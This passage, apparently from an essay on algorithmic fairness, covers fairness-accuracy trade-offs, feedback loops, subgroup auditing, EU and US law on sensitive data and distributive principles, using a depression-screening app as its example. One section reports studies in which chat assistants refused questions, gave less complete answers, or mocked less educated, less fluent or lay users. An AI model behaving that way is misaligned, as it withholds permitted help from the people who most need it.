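Personalisation cuts total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 remaining errors fall on older women, for whom the generic model made none. The cause is the simplicity of the linear model. Because it adds up points for age and sex, its scores must satisfy

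older women = younger women + older men − younger men.

The model can classify younger women, older men and younger men correctly only if it gives the first two groups positive scores and the third a negative score. The score for older women is then positive too, so the model wrongly flags them. A linear model has to get at least one of the four groups wrong, and older women are the smallest group.

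Total errors fall to zero if people can choose between the two models. Older women keep the generic model, while younger women and older men opt in to the personalised one. Younger men get a correct result either way, so they have no reason to disclose their age and sex.

This works so neatly because Joren and colleagues made everyone within a group identical, and because the generic model happens to be right about exactly the people the personalised model gets wrong. If both models had failed older women, choosing between them would not have helped. A slightly more flexible model, with a separate term for being both older and female, would have made no errors and needed no opt-out, but everyone would have had to disclose their age and sex.

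The example also depends on people wanting accurate predictions and knowing which model is better for them. Joren and colleagues note that people may not always want accuracy. For example, a patient hoping for a transplant would benefit from an overestimate of their risk of organ failure. To help people judge which model is better for them, their system shows users how much accuracy they can expect to gain by disclosing a trait. That figure is an estimate and may be inaccurate for a small group.

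Joren and colleagues set two rules for real systems of this kind. People who disclose nothing must get predictions as good as those of the best model trained without personal information, and each further disclosure must improve the predictions a person can expect. The researchers tried such systems on clinical prediction tasks and found better performance for all groups that reported personal data.

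### Is the current model on the frontier?

Helping group B must hurt group A only if the current model is already on the trade-off frontier. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test that can show when a model is not on the frontier. It checks whether some alternative is more accurate for each group and also has a smaller gap between them.

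The analyst splits the data in two, uses one half to build a rival model, and compares it with the current model on the other half. The rival must be significantly better on all three counts. A lucky split could produce a false success, so the analyst repeats this with new splits and takes the median p-value. For a test at the usual 5% level, the median must be below 0.025. Using the median also makes it harder for someone to keep splitting the data until they get the answer they want.

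Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the riskiest 3% of patients in an extra-care programme. The data covered 43,202 white patients and 5,582 Black patients. They counted the algorithm as more accurate for a group if the patients it enrolled from that group had more chronic illnesses the following year. In the first of seven splits, a rival model raised the average from 6.3 to 7.4 illnesses for enrolled Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 for enrolled white patients, which shrank the gap between the groups from 1.19 to 0.09. The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests indicated that the hospital could have cut the gap by 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

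The hospital's algorithm did badly because it predicted the cost of patients' care, while the rival predicted their illnesses. In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that many supposed trade-offs come from choosing the wrong thing to predict. A change that makes an algorithm worse at predicting costs may make it better at finding sick people. Cofone also argues that fairness can't conflict with accuracy when fairness is itself measured by accuracy, as with equal error rates. That goes too far, because in the test-score example above, equal error rates require a coin toss unless the model knows each person's group.

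Some patients could still lose out under the hospital's rival model. The programme had a fixed number of places, so every patient the model added would displace someone else. The accuracy measure covered only the patients who got in, so it could improve for white patients even if fewer of them did. An earlier study of the same hospital found that predicting illness instead of cost made the numbers of Black and white patients in the programme more equal. Better predictions could still direct the places to sicker people in both groups.

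The test is also better at disproving a trade-off than at proving one. If the analyst finds no better model, there may be none, or the analyst may have searched badly. The result depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Before anyone trained the Google speech model on disordered speech, a search limited to the existing recordings might have found no way to help people with speech disorders without making the model worse for other users.

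## Whom does a system favour if nobody decides?

If nobody decides whom a system should serve best, it will usually favour the group that supplies the most data. The standard way to build a model, *average-error training*, minimises error over all users counted together. A team can use it without discussing fairness, but it still determines whose errors the model reduces. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) blame average-error training for speech recognisers that are accurate overall but make many more mistakes with minority accents.

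### How the larger group wins

Training that minimises average error would pick Model 1 from the three models in the first section, because it makes the fewest errors overall. Every error counts the same, and A has four times as many users as B, so a difference of 4 percentage points in A (32 people) outweighs a difference of 10 points in B (20 people).

If *b* is the share of users who belong to B, the average error rates are

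Model 1: 0.10 × (1 − b) + 0.30 × b = 0.10 + 0.20b

Model 2: 0.14 × (1 − b) + 0.20 × b = 0.14 + 0.06b.

Models 1 and 2 make the same number of errors when B's share is b = 0.04 / 0.14, or about 29%. Training picks Model 1 below that share and Model 2 above it. It never picks Model 3, which makes 220 errors whatever B's share is.

| Users in A | Users in B | Errors, Model 1 | Errors, Model 2 | Training picks |
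|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 120 | 146 | Model 1 |
| 800 | 200 | 140 | 152 | Model 1 |
| 700 | 300 | 160 | 158 | Model 2 |
| 500 | 500 | 200 | 170 | Model 2 |

The people in B have the same symptoms and needs in every row. Their risk of a wrong result falls from 30% to 20% between the second row and the third only because there are more of them.

Training weights B by its share of the training data, which may differ from its share of the users. Suppose B makes up 40% of the app's users but only 20% of the students who took part in the original study. Training would still pick Model 1, even though Model 2 would make fewer errors overall among real users (164 per 1,000 rather than 180).

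Something similar can happen when companies test a device mainly on one group. *(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) discusses pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Researchers had tested the devices on mostly white populations, and the devices are less reliable for people of colour. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these errors delayed recognition of dangerously low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients.

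### When badly served users leave

A gap between groups can widen if people stop using a system that works badly for them. They then supply less data, so the next version of the model may suit them even less. Hashimoto and colleagues described this loop with a simple model. In each round, some users quit, new ones arrive and the team retrains on whoever is there:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new arrivals.

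The share of users who stay is calculated separately for each group, and it falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version of the calculation, a group with an error rate of 30% keeps 70% of its users.

Under that version, a small disadvantage can grow quickly in the screening app. Suppose the app starts with 700 users in A and 300 in B, and 70 people join A and 30 join B each round. The team always uses whichever of Models 1 and 2 makes fewer errors among current users.

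| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 30.0% | Model 2 |
| 1 | 672 | 270 | 28.7% | Model 2 |
| 2 | 648 | 246 | 27.5% | Model 1 |
| 3 | 653 | 202 | 23.6% | Model 1 |
| Long run | 700 | 100 | 12.5% | Model 1 |

Model 2 has a slightly higher error rate for B than for A, so B's share of users shrinks. By the second round it has fallen below 29%, and training switches to Model 1. B's error rate jumps to 30% and its users leave faster. In the long run B makes up only an eighth of the users, although it still makes up 30% of the people who try the app. The company may not see a problem, because the app ends up with 800 users under Model 1 and would have had only 650 if the team had kept Model 2.

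Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the loop can start even when two groups begin with the same number of users and nearly the same accuracy. In their simulation, one rule classified both groups well, but the best rule for either group did no better than chance on the other. Random differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

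They also worked out a condition under which an equal balance must break down. For *K* groups of the same size with the same error, the balance is unstable if

ρ > K × (1 − s) / d.

Here *s* is the share of users who stay, *d* is how fast that share drops as error rises, and *ρ* measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' errors. In the paper's example, a model must give everyone the same number, but half the users want −1 and half want 1, so an answer of 0 is equally wrong for both. With the paper's retention rule, *ρ* is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so any slight imbalance grows until the model serves only one group. The loop is most dangerous where the groups' interests already conflict, because if reducing one group's error barely raised the other's, *ρ* would be small and the condition would not hold.

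For a more realistic test, the researchers built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. They varied the share of each dialect and compared training that minimises average error with a method that concentrates on the largest errors. A thousand crowdworkers each copied out ten tweets with one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed these answers into their model of the loop. In the simulation, concentrating on the largest errors raised the median satisfaction of African-American English users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who stayed from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for Standard American English users.

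The workers in this study said what they would do after copying other people's tweets, but none of them stopped using a product, so their answers are weak evidence about what people do with their own phones. People also have to notice an error before they can leave because of it. Someone whose phone keeps suggesting the wrong word will notice at once, but a depressed student whom a screening app wrongly clears may never find out. The loop is therefore more plausible for autocomplete or speech recognition than for screening.

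People may also stay with a system for reasons other than its accuracy. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users of speaker verification or medical diagnosis as staying if the system classifies them correctly, but applicants for loans or jobs as staying if they are approved. A lender that was equally accurate for two groups could therefore lose more applicants from the group it rejected more often. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and others that imposing a fairness rule at each step does not guarantee fairness over time.

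### Who pays for experiments

Many systems learn by trying different options on people, which engineers call *exploration*. Some users get the worse option so that the system can find the better one, and most of the benefit goes to people who come later.

Testing can expose a larger share of a small group to the worse option. Suppose the screening app can give two kinds of sleep advice and nobody knows which works better. To compare them equally precisely in each group, the team might try each kind on 40 people in A and 40 in B. The 40 people in each group who get the worse advice make up 5% of A and 20% of B, so a user in B is four times as likely to get it.

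The team could spread the burden evenly by enrolling 10% of each group, but then only 10 people in B would try each kind of advice. If about half of people benefit, the typical sampling error in the difference between the two kinds' success rates would be 22 percentage points in B and 11 in A, so the team would learn much less about what helps B. Leaving B out of the experiment would spare its members any risk, but they would then get whatever worked for A.

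Some systems reduce the number of people who get worse advice by moving users to whichever option looks better as results come in. This can go wrong if the better advice happens to fail for the first few people in group B. The app may then rarely offer it to that group again, and so never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

Barocas and colleagues point out that checking a model for unequal errors between groups can help or harm the people whose data the check uses. Members of a small group may each have to answer more questionnaires so that a team can measure the model's error rate for that group.

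### Unequal answers from chat assistants

Chat assistants adapt to what people say about themselves and how they write, which can give some users worse answers even if nobody intended it. Research from 2024 to 2026 found such differences in both older and newer models. The newer ones often give slightly less complete answers to people whose writing is less expert or less fluent.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Some of the imaginary users had doctorates and others had little schooling, and they also differed in their English and country of origin. The researchers compared the models' answers with those they gave without a biography. In one experiment, they varied only education and country. The table shows the percentage of science questions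 each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, even the educated American's, which suggests that the cause was the extra text rather than the user's disadvantage. With a separate set of biographies, however, GPT-4 also scored two or three points lower on science questions for less educated users from all three countries tested.

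Refusals were part of the problem with Claude Opus. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no biography. It wouldn't tell one such user on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered correctly for everyone else. Some of its replies also used condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English.

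Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves that way before asking a question, but assistants with a memory may store similar facts. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. When the memory described the user as anxious and not good with numbers, three models left out critical information 7 to 12 percentage points more often than when it held irrelevant notes. For the other two, including GPT-6 Luna, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

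How a user words a question can also affect the answer. For *MIRA* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in several ways, in English and Chinese, and put them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some versions used accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked for the same information in less technical, less organised language. Another model scored how much important information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The less expert wording raised the score by 0.117 points on average, and all five models showed the effect in both languages. Informal wording alone made almost no difference. The problem was missing information, as two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

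This effect is small. The average scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, nearly seven times as much, so a user's choice of assistant mattered far more than their wording. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether people understood the answers, and some readers might learn more from a simpler answer that left something out.

Fluency in English has a similar effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help from Chinese speakers and used a language model to translate them into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

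They rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency. For each aspect kept in the analysis, a one-point improvement was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Some of the difference between prompts may be due to missing information, because one aspect was how well the prompt developed its ideas, and a model can't use details that a translation has left out. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the original meaning.

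Switching to another language may not help. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the grading model was biased against some languages, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. English speakers are not always favoured, however. Xu and colleagues found that four of their five models gave more complete medical answers in Chinese than in English.

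Assistants may also tell patients less than they tell doctors. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 22 pairs of medical questions, with a patient and a doctor asking about the same problem in each pair. In one pair, someone has ten days of a sedative left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to taper safely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for reducing the dose to the doctor but not to the patient, though it warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get more medication.

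The size of this gap depends heavily on who grades the answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, answers to patients were 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors when Claude Opus 4.6 graded them, and 0.22 points worse when Gemini 3 Flash did. Two other graders found gaps of 0.16 and 0.07, which could have been due to chance. The paired questions also differed in wording and in some clinical details. A checklist of things each answer should have included is more telling. For advice likely to conflict with safety training, such as a schedule for reducing a dose, the models scored 69% with patients and 82% with doctors. For other advice, they scored 71% and 73%. Some of this caution may be sensible, since a doctor can supervise a patient who is coming off a drug, but it does most harm to people who have no doctor to ask.

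Researchers have not established why assistants treat users differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer those that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. Xu and colleagues suggest that models infer a lack of expertise from the wording and simplify the medical content along with the language. If so, the problem comes from adaptation itself, because the assistant responds to a real difference between users in a way that leaves some of them knowing less.

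### Which groups do developers check?

Developers could catch such differences by measuring errors for each group, but in sensing research few do. Yfantidou and colleagues extended their review of a leading journal on mobile and wearable computing to cover papers from 2018 to 2025. Of the 957 papers their search returned, about 58% of the journal's output, only 89 (9%) met the inclusion criteria, which required a numerical comparison of performance or bias across sensitive attributes. Those 89 are about 5% of everything the journal published, much the same as the 5% reported for 2018 to 2022, so there is little sign that the practice is spreading, at least in this journal.

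One reason is that research on behavioural sensing often puts model performance first, as Zhang writes in her dissertation. The field's small samples are another obstacle, since a study of 60 people may include too few from any minority group to measure the error rate for that group.

Companies have more data but face other obstacles. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners, and found that the problems commercial teams faced did not always match the solutions fairness researchers offered. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) cites research on high-stakes systems in which practitioners had trouble working out which demographic groups to focus on. It also notes that fairness commitments can be hard to reconcile with product goals.

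When a company publishes only overall results, outsiders can't make the comparison either. Yfantidou and colleagues cite a white paper on how well the Apple Watch estimates cardio fitness. It did not report participants' race or break down the results by demographic group, so readers could not tell which groups got the most accurate estimates.

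## What do users' backgrounds and needs tell a designer?

Knowing users' backgrounds and needs helps a designer work out how an error would harm each group, but it doesn't settle which group should come first. Zhang and colleagues recommended using this knowledge to choose. It is a better guide than the make-up of the training data. But people can have a claim to better service on several grounds, and one group may have the stronger claim on one ground while another group has the stronger claim on a different one.

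### Reasons to put a group first

At least six kinds of fact could support a claim to priority. The examples come from the depression screening app.

| Ground | Example | Why it might count |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | A missed case is more likely to make these students drop out | Preventing the error avoids more harm |
| Greater need | These students will become seriously ill without treatment | Serious harm has a stronger claim than inconvenience |
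| Worse prior position | These students are already poor, ill or isolated | The same help may matter more to people who have less |
| Fewer alternatives | These students have no therapist and live alone | Nobody else is likely to catch the app's mistake |
| Past exclusion | Earlier studies recruited few students like these | Developers may owe the group a remedy |
| Greater numbers | Group A has 800 users and group B has 200 | Helping more people may do more good |

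Users with greater needs often have more at stake, but not always. A severely depressed student who already sees a therapist has a great need for treatment but may have little at stake if the app makes mistakes.

In "Claims of Need" (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins separated needs that depend on a goal from needs that don't. Someone who wants to win a step-counting contest needs an accurate pedometer, but they could give up the contest. In the stronger sense, a person needs something only if they would suffer harm without it in every realistic and acceptable outcome. Wiggins also asked how bad the harm would be, how soon it would come and whether a substitute would do. A depressed student needs help by these tests, but may not need this app if a weekly call from a nurse would work as well. The best way for a designer to meet a serious need may therefore be something other than changing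 the algorithm.

Prior position is a separate consideration. If a missed case lowers one student's wellbeing from 80 to 70 on a 100-point scale and another's from 40 to 30, the stakes are equal because both lose 10 points. A designer would put the second student first only if they think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less.

Users who were excluded in the past can have a complaint that doesn't depend on their present needs. People of colour, including those who are healthy and rich, have a complaint against companies that tested pulse oximeters mostly on white patients. Past exclusion also suggests where new data would help most.

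### Why accuracy is not welfare

The three models in the first section compare differently when errors harm some users more than others. Suppose a wrong result does twice as much harm to a user in B as to a user in A, perhaps because fewer people in B have a therapist.

| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total cost if all errors cost 1 | Total cost if errors in B cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 200 |
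| Model 2 | 112 | 40 | 152 | 192 |
| Model 3 | 176 | 44 | 220 | 264 |

Model 2 now does the least harm, although it still makes more mistakes than Model 1. A unit of harm counts equally whoever suffers it, so errors in B weigh more only because they do more damage.

A designer doesn't need to know the exact costs to use this method. If *k* is the cost of an error in B compared with one in A, Models 1 and 2 do equal harm when

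80 + 60k = 112 + 40k, which gives k = 1.6.

The team only has to judge whether an error in B is more or less than 1.6 times as harmful as one in A. Even that may be hard, because the harm varies within a group. If an error does 1 unit of harm to students in half of B and 3 units to those in the other half, the average is 2, but the students in the first half have no more at stake than students in A. Asking who has a therapist would then identify students with high stakes better than asking who belongs to B.

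Counting all mistakes equally also ignores the difference in harm between missing a depressed student and wrongly flagging a healthy one. Suppose 100 of the 200 users in B are depressed. Model 1 misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 40 healthy users, while Model 2 misses 30 and wrongly flags 10. If a missed case does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm in B, measured in false alarms, is 20 × 5 + 40 = 140 under Model 1 and 30 × 5 + 10 = 160 under Model 2. Model 2 therefore does more harm in B even though it makes a third fewer mistakes.

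A correct result helps people only if it leads to something useful. If the campus clinic has a six-month waiting list, correctly flagging a student may do little except worry them.

### Judging a system by its results

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that designers should focus more on what happens to people and less on whether an algorithm satisfies a formal fairness rule. Popular rules include leaving race out of the inputs, making the same share of positive decisions in every group, and equalising error rates. In their main example, all three rules lead to worse decisions for both minority and white patients.

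The example is screening for type 2 diabetes. Early detection helps people manage the disease, but a test costs money and may mean time off work. Earlier research suggested that a typical patient benefits from a test if their risk of having diabetes is above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data on 18,000 American adults to build two models of that risk. Both used age and body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height, and one also used race and ethnicity.

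The model without race underestimated the risk of diabetes for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, it estimated a risk of about 1.15%, too low to justify a test, though close to 2% of similar patients had diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimated a risk of 1.9% when the true figure was 1.3%. If race were left out, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would get a test whose expected drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

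Equalising error rates also causes problems here. With race included and a threshold of 1.5% for everyone, the false negative rate is 1.7% for white patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients. The gap exists because more white patients have a risk below 1.5%, where a test does more harm than good on average, but a designer who looked only at the gap might put white patients first. To bring both rates to 0.7%, doctors would have to test white patients whose risk was above 0.9% and Asian patients only if theirs was above 2.5%, which would give some people in each group a worse decision.

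If an algorithm makes more errors for one group, that is therefore not in itself a reason to favour the group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think differences in errors are more informative in speech recognition, because they see little reason to expect one racial group's speech to be much harder to transcribe than another's.

They also accept that some people will object to using race, whatever the results. One objection is that making decisions about someone because of their group is wrong in itself. Another is that such models may encourage belief in inherent racial differences and deepen some patients' distrust of medicine. A designer who judges by results can take the second objection into account, although it is hard to weigh against missed cases of diabetes. Someone who holds the first view might reject race-based predictions even if they improved everyone's health.

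The method also depends on measuring the right thing. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses alone, rather than on diagnoses combined with blood tests, underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers suggest that these patients are less likely to have been diagnosed because they have less access to care. A team that used therapy records to identify students who need help could likewise overlook those who have never been able to see a therapist.

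The 1.5% threshold is also limited, because it is set for a typical patient. The test might be worthwhile only at a higher risk for someone who would lose a day's pay to take it. The example uses better facts about risk, but a single threshold is right only if the stakes are the same for everyone.

### What the facts leave open

Diabetes screening is a relatively easy case because patients don't compete for tests. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that the United States could afford to screen every adult regularly if that made medical sense. Their other example has a fixed budget, and the facts support more than one answer.

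In many American courts, a person who misses a hearing may be arrested and jailed, and some people miss hearings because they can't get there. In one simulation, a city has $10,000 to spend on rides for 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents with court dates. As in Boston, the Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

| Policy | White residents who avoid jail | Black residents who avoid jail | Total |
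|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as many people as possible out of jail | 510 | 220 | 730 |
| Give each group half the rides | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| Give Black residents 70% of the rides | 190 | 430 | 620 |

Moving from the first policy to the second keeps 135 more Black residents and 155 fewer white residents out of jail. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which policy is best. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues write that there is no "correct" choice, because the choice depends on how much the distribution matters compared with the total.

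The choice is just as hard when two groups have different grounds for priority. The team behind the screening app might be able to make only one improvement. It could collect data from students who work at night, whom earlier studies left out, and prevent 20 errors. Or it could improve the app for students who have no access to a counsellor and prevent eight errors, each 2.5 times as harmful. Both options would prevent the same total harm. The first prevents more errors and helps a group that was previously excluded, while the second prevents more harmful errors and helps students with fewer alternatives.

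More interviews might reveal that the team had misjudged users' losses, but they could not establish whether one large loss matters more than several small ones, or how much past exclusion should count. The designer needs a principle that ranks users' claims to decide those questions. Adding up the losses already relies on such a principle, since it assumes that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another.

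### Choosing the groups

A designer has to decide which groups to look at before comparing their claims. Kearns, Neel and colleagues showed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) that a system can look fair on each attribute separately while treating people with different combinations of those attributes very differently. The invented error rates below illustrate the problem for four subgroups of equal size.

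| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation students | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Other students | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Error rates show no disparity when compared by gender alone or by first-generation status alone. But wrong results are three times as likely for first-generation men, and for women who are not first-generation, as for everyone else.

Checking every combination of attributes soon leaves too little data for each. The five attributes in the depression study, each split in two, produce 32 combinations. With about 700 person-terms, that leaves an average of 22 for each combination, or five or six in each yearly dataset. Kearns and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for the subgroup with the worst treatment. Their measure multiplies the size of a gap by, roughly, the subgroup's share of the population. If the limit is 0.01,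 a subgroup with 20% of users can have a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and one with 2% of users can have a gap of up to 50. This weighting stops chance results in tiny subgroups from dominating the search, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a gap is real. If a detector misses three of ten depressed students in a subgroup, its false negative rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If it misses 30 of 100, the interval is about 21% to 40%. In the study of school pupils, the model's mean squared error for cognitive engagement was 1.54 after health lessons and 0.48 after English lessons, but only eight pupils answered the survey after a health lesson, and each answered it once.

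Zhang and colleagues noted that disabled pupils, homeless young people and religious minorities may feel isolated at school, which can affect their engagement. Of the identities they listed, they reported a result only for gender, where they found no disparity. A designer can't infer anything about the other pupils from that result, and those pupils' absence from the data is no reason to rank their claims lower.

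Designers can also group people by what they do. In *The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform*, Schelenz, Bison and colleagues describe WeNet, an online platform that connects students who can help one another. They define users' diversity mainly by "social practices", or routine behaviour. Each practice combines skills, the meaning people attach to it, and the objects and places it requires. For the screening app, one such group might be people who travel to run stressful errands.

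This approach has problems too. Schelenz and colleagues point out that a practice such as walking includes almost everyone, while a very specific definition may exclude people who do the same thing differently. Common habits can also dominate the data, so an algorithm may miss what minorities do. If only psychology students take part in a study, the results may not apply to the rest of the university.

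### The costs of asking people who they are

To check whether the app fails immigrants or gay students, a team has to find out which students belong to these groups. The team may then hold a list that links depression scores to immigration status or sexual orientation. For some students, a leak of that list would do more harm than a wrong prediction. Those with the most to fear may also refuse to answer, which would leave them out of the data used for the check.

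Fixed categories can do harm even if the data stay private. Schelenz and colleagues note that some transgender people reject every gender label, and argue that recording them under one denies their identity. Categories based on behaviour can carry stereotypes. People tend to associate ballet with girls and football with boys, for example, so recording a seemingly neutral interest may bring assumptions about gender into the system.

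A team can reduce these drawbacks by asking only for information it will use. If the stakes for users depend on whether they have access to a therapist, the team can ask about that and not about immigration status. To measure a disparity, the team may need background data from only a sample of volunteers.

### What the law allows

As of late 2026, European law permits some use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the rule on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the specially protected data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, and sexual orientation. Disability would usually count as health data. Gender, age, income and first-generation status are not on the list, though ordinary data protection law still covers them.

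The rule comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The original Act let only providers of high-risk AI systems process these data to correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. They may process the data only where strictly necessary to deal with bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination.

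A team must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data it uses, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review (2026) reports that EU data protection authorities asked in January for the processing to remain strictly necessary and for its scope to be clear.

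These conditions suit a team that wants to audit a model or retrain it once, but they fit poorly with a model that needs each user's race or sexual orientation for every prediction. A team using such a model would probably need another legal basis, such as the user's explicit consent.

Outside high-risk systems, the new permission creates no duty to look for bias. The start dates for the high-risk duties have kept changing. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide promoted by Microsoft, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

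American rules vary by sector and state, and those on lending changed sharply in 2026. Since 1977, a federal credit regulation had included an "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the consumer law centre NCLC, links the change to a 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using such tests in regulation and enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

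The same rule limits how lenders can put a group first. US law lets them set up special credit programmes for people who might otherwise be refused loans or get worse terms. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the bureau has barred some of these programmes from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The restriction doesn't apply to a depression app, but it could stop a lender from reserving such a programme for a racial group, even if the lender knew that the group had been excluded in the past and concluded that it deserved priority.

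## Should the system serve the greatest number, the worst served, or everyone equally?

Philosophers and economists have defended at least five principles for dividing benefits between people. These principles lead to different choices among the three models for the depression screening app. Group A has 800 users and group B has 200. The error rates in A and B are 10% and 30% under Model 1, 14% and 20% under Model 2, and 22% in both groups under Model 3. The choices below assume that every error does the same harm.

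| Principle | Aim | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Fewest errors overall | Model 1 (140 errors) |
| Strict equality | No gap between groups | Model 3 (no gap) |
| Maximin | Lowest error rate for the worst-served group | Model 2 (20%) |
| Sufficiency | Every group's error rate within a set limit | Depends on the limit |
| Priority | Fewest errors, with extra weight on errors that fall on worse-off people | Model 1 or 2, depending on the weight |

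### The greatest total

Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. When the number of users is fixed, the option with the largest total also has the highest average. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended maximizing the average with a thought experiment in which a self-interested person has an equal chance of being anyone affected by a choice. If that person could be any of the app's 1,000 users, they would choose Model 1, because their risk of a wrong result would be 14.0%, compared with 15.2% under Model 2 and 22.0% under Model 3.

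Critics reply that a society isn't one person. Someone may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but a student in B gets nothing back when a student in A gains. The philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines an act that greatly burdens one person and gives small benefits to many people who are much better off. A utilitarian could tell the victim that they would have accepted the act as a gamble if they'd had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Parfit thinks the victim could fairly answer that right and wrong do not depend on which gambles a self-interested person would take.

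Utilitarians can soften this objection by replying that they count welfare rather than errors. Money and services usually do more good for people who have little, so maximising total welfare often means favouring the worse off. But this defence depends on the facts, because a utilitarian will help someone else if a badly off student is hard to help.

### Equality at everyone's expense

Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. A person who cared only about this would choose Model 3, even though Model 2 makes fewer errors in both groups. Moving from Model 2 to Model 3 is *levelling down*, or reaching equality by making better-served people worse off without helping anyone. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 is not levelling down, because 20 fewer people in B get a wrong result.

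Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, turned levelling down into an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though no blind person would gain anything, and many people find this absurd.

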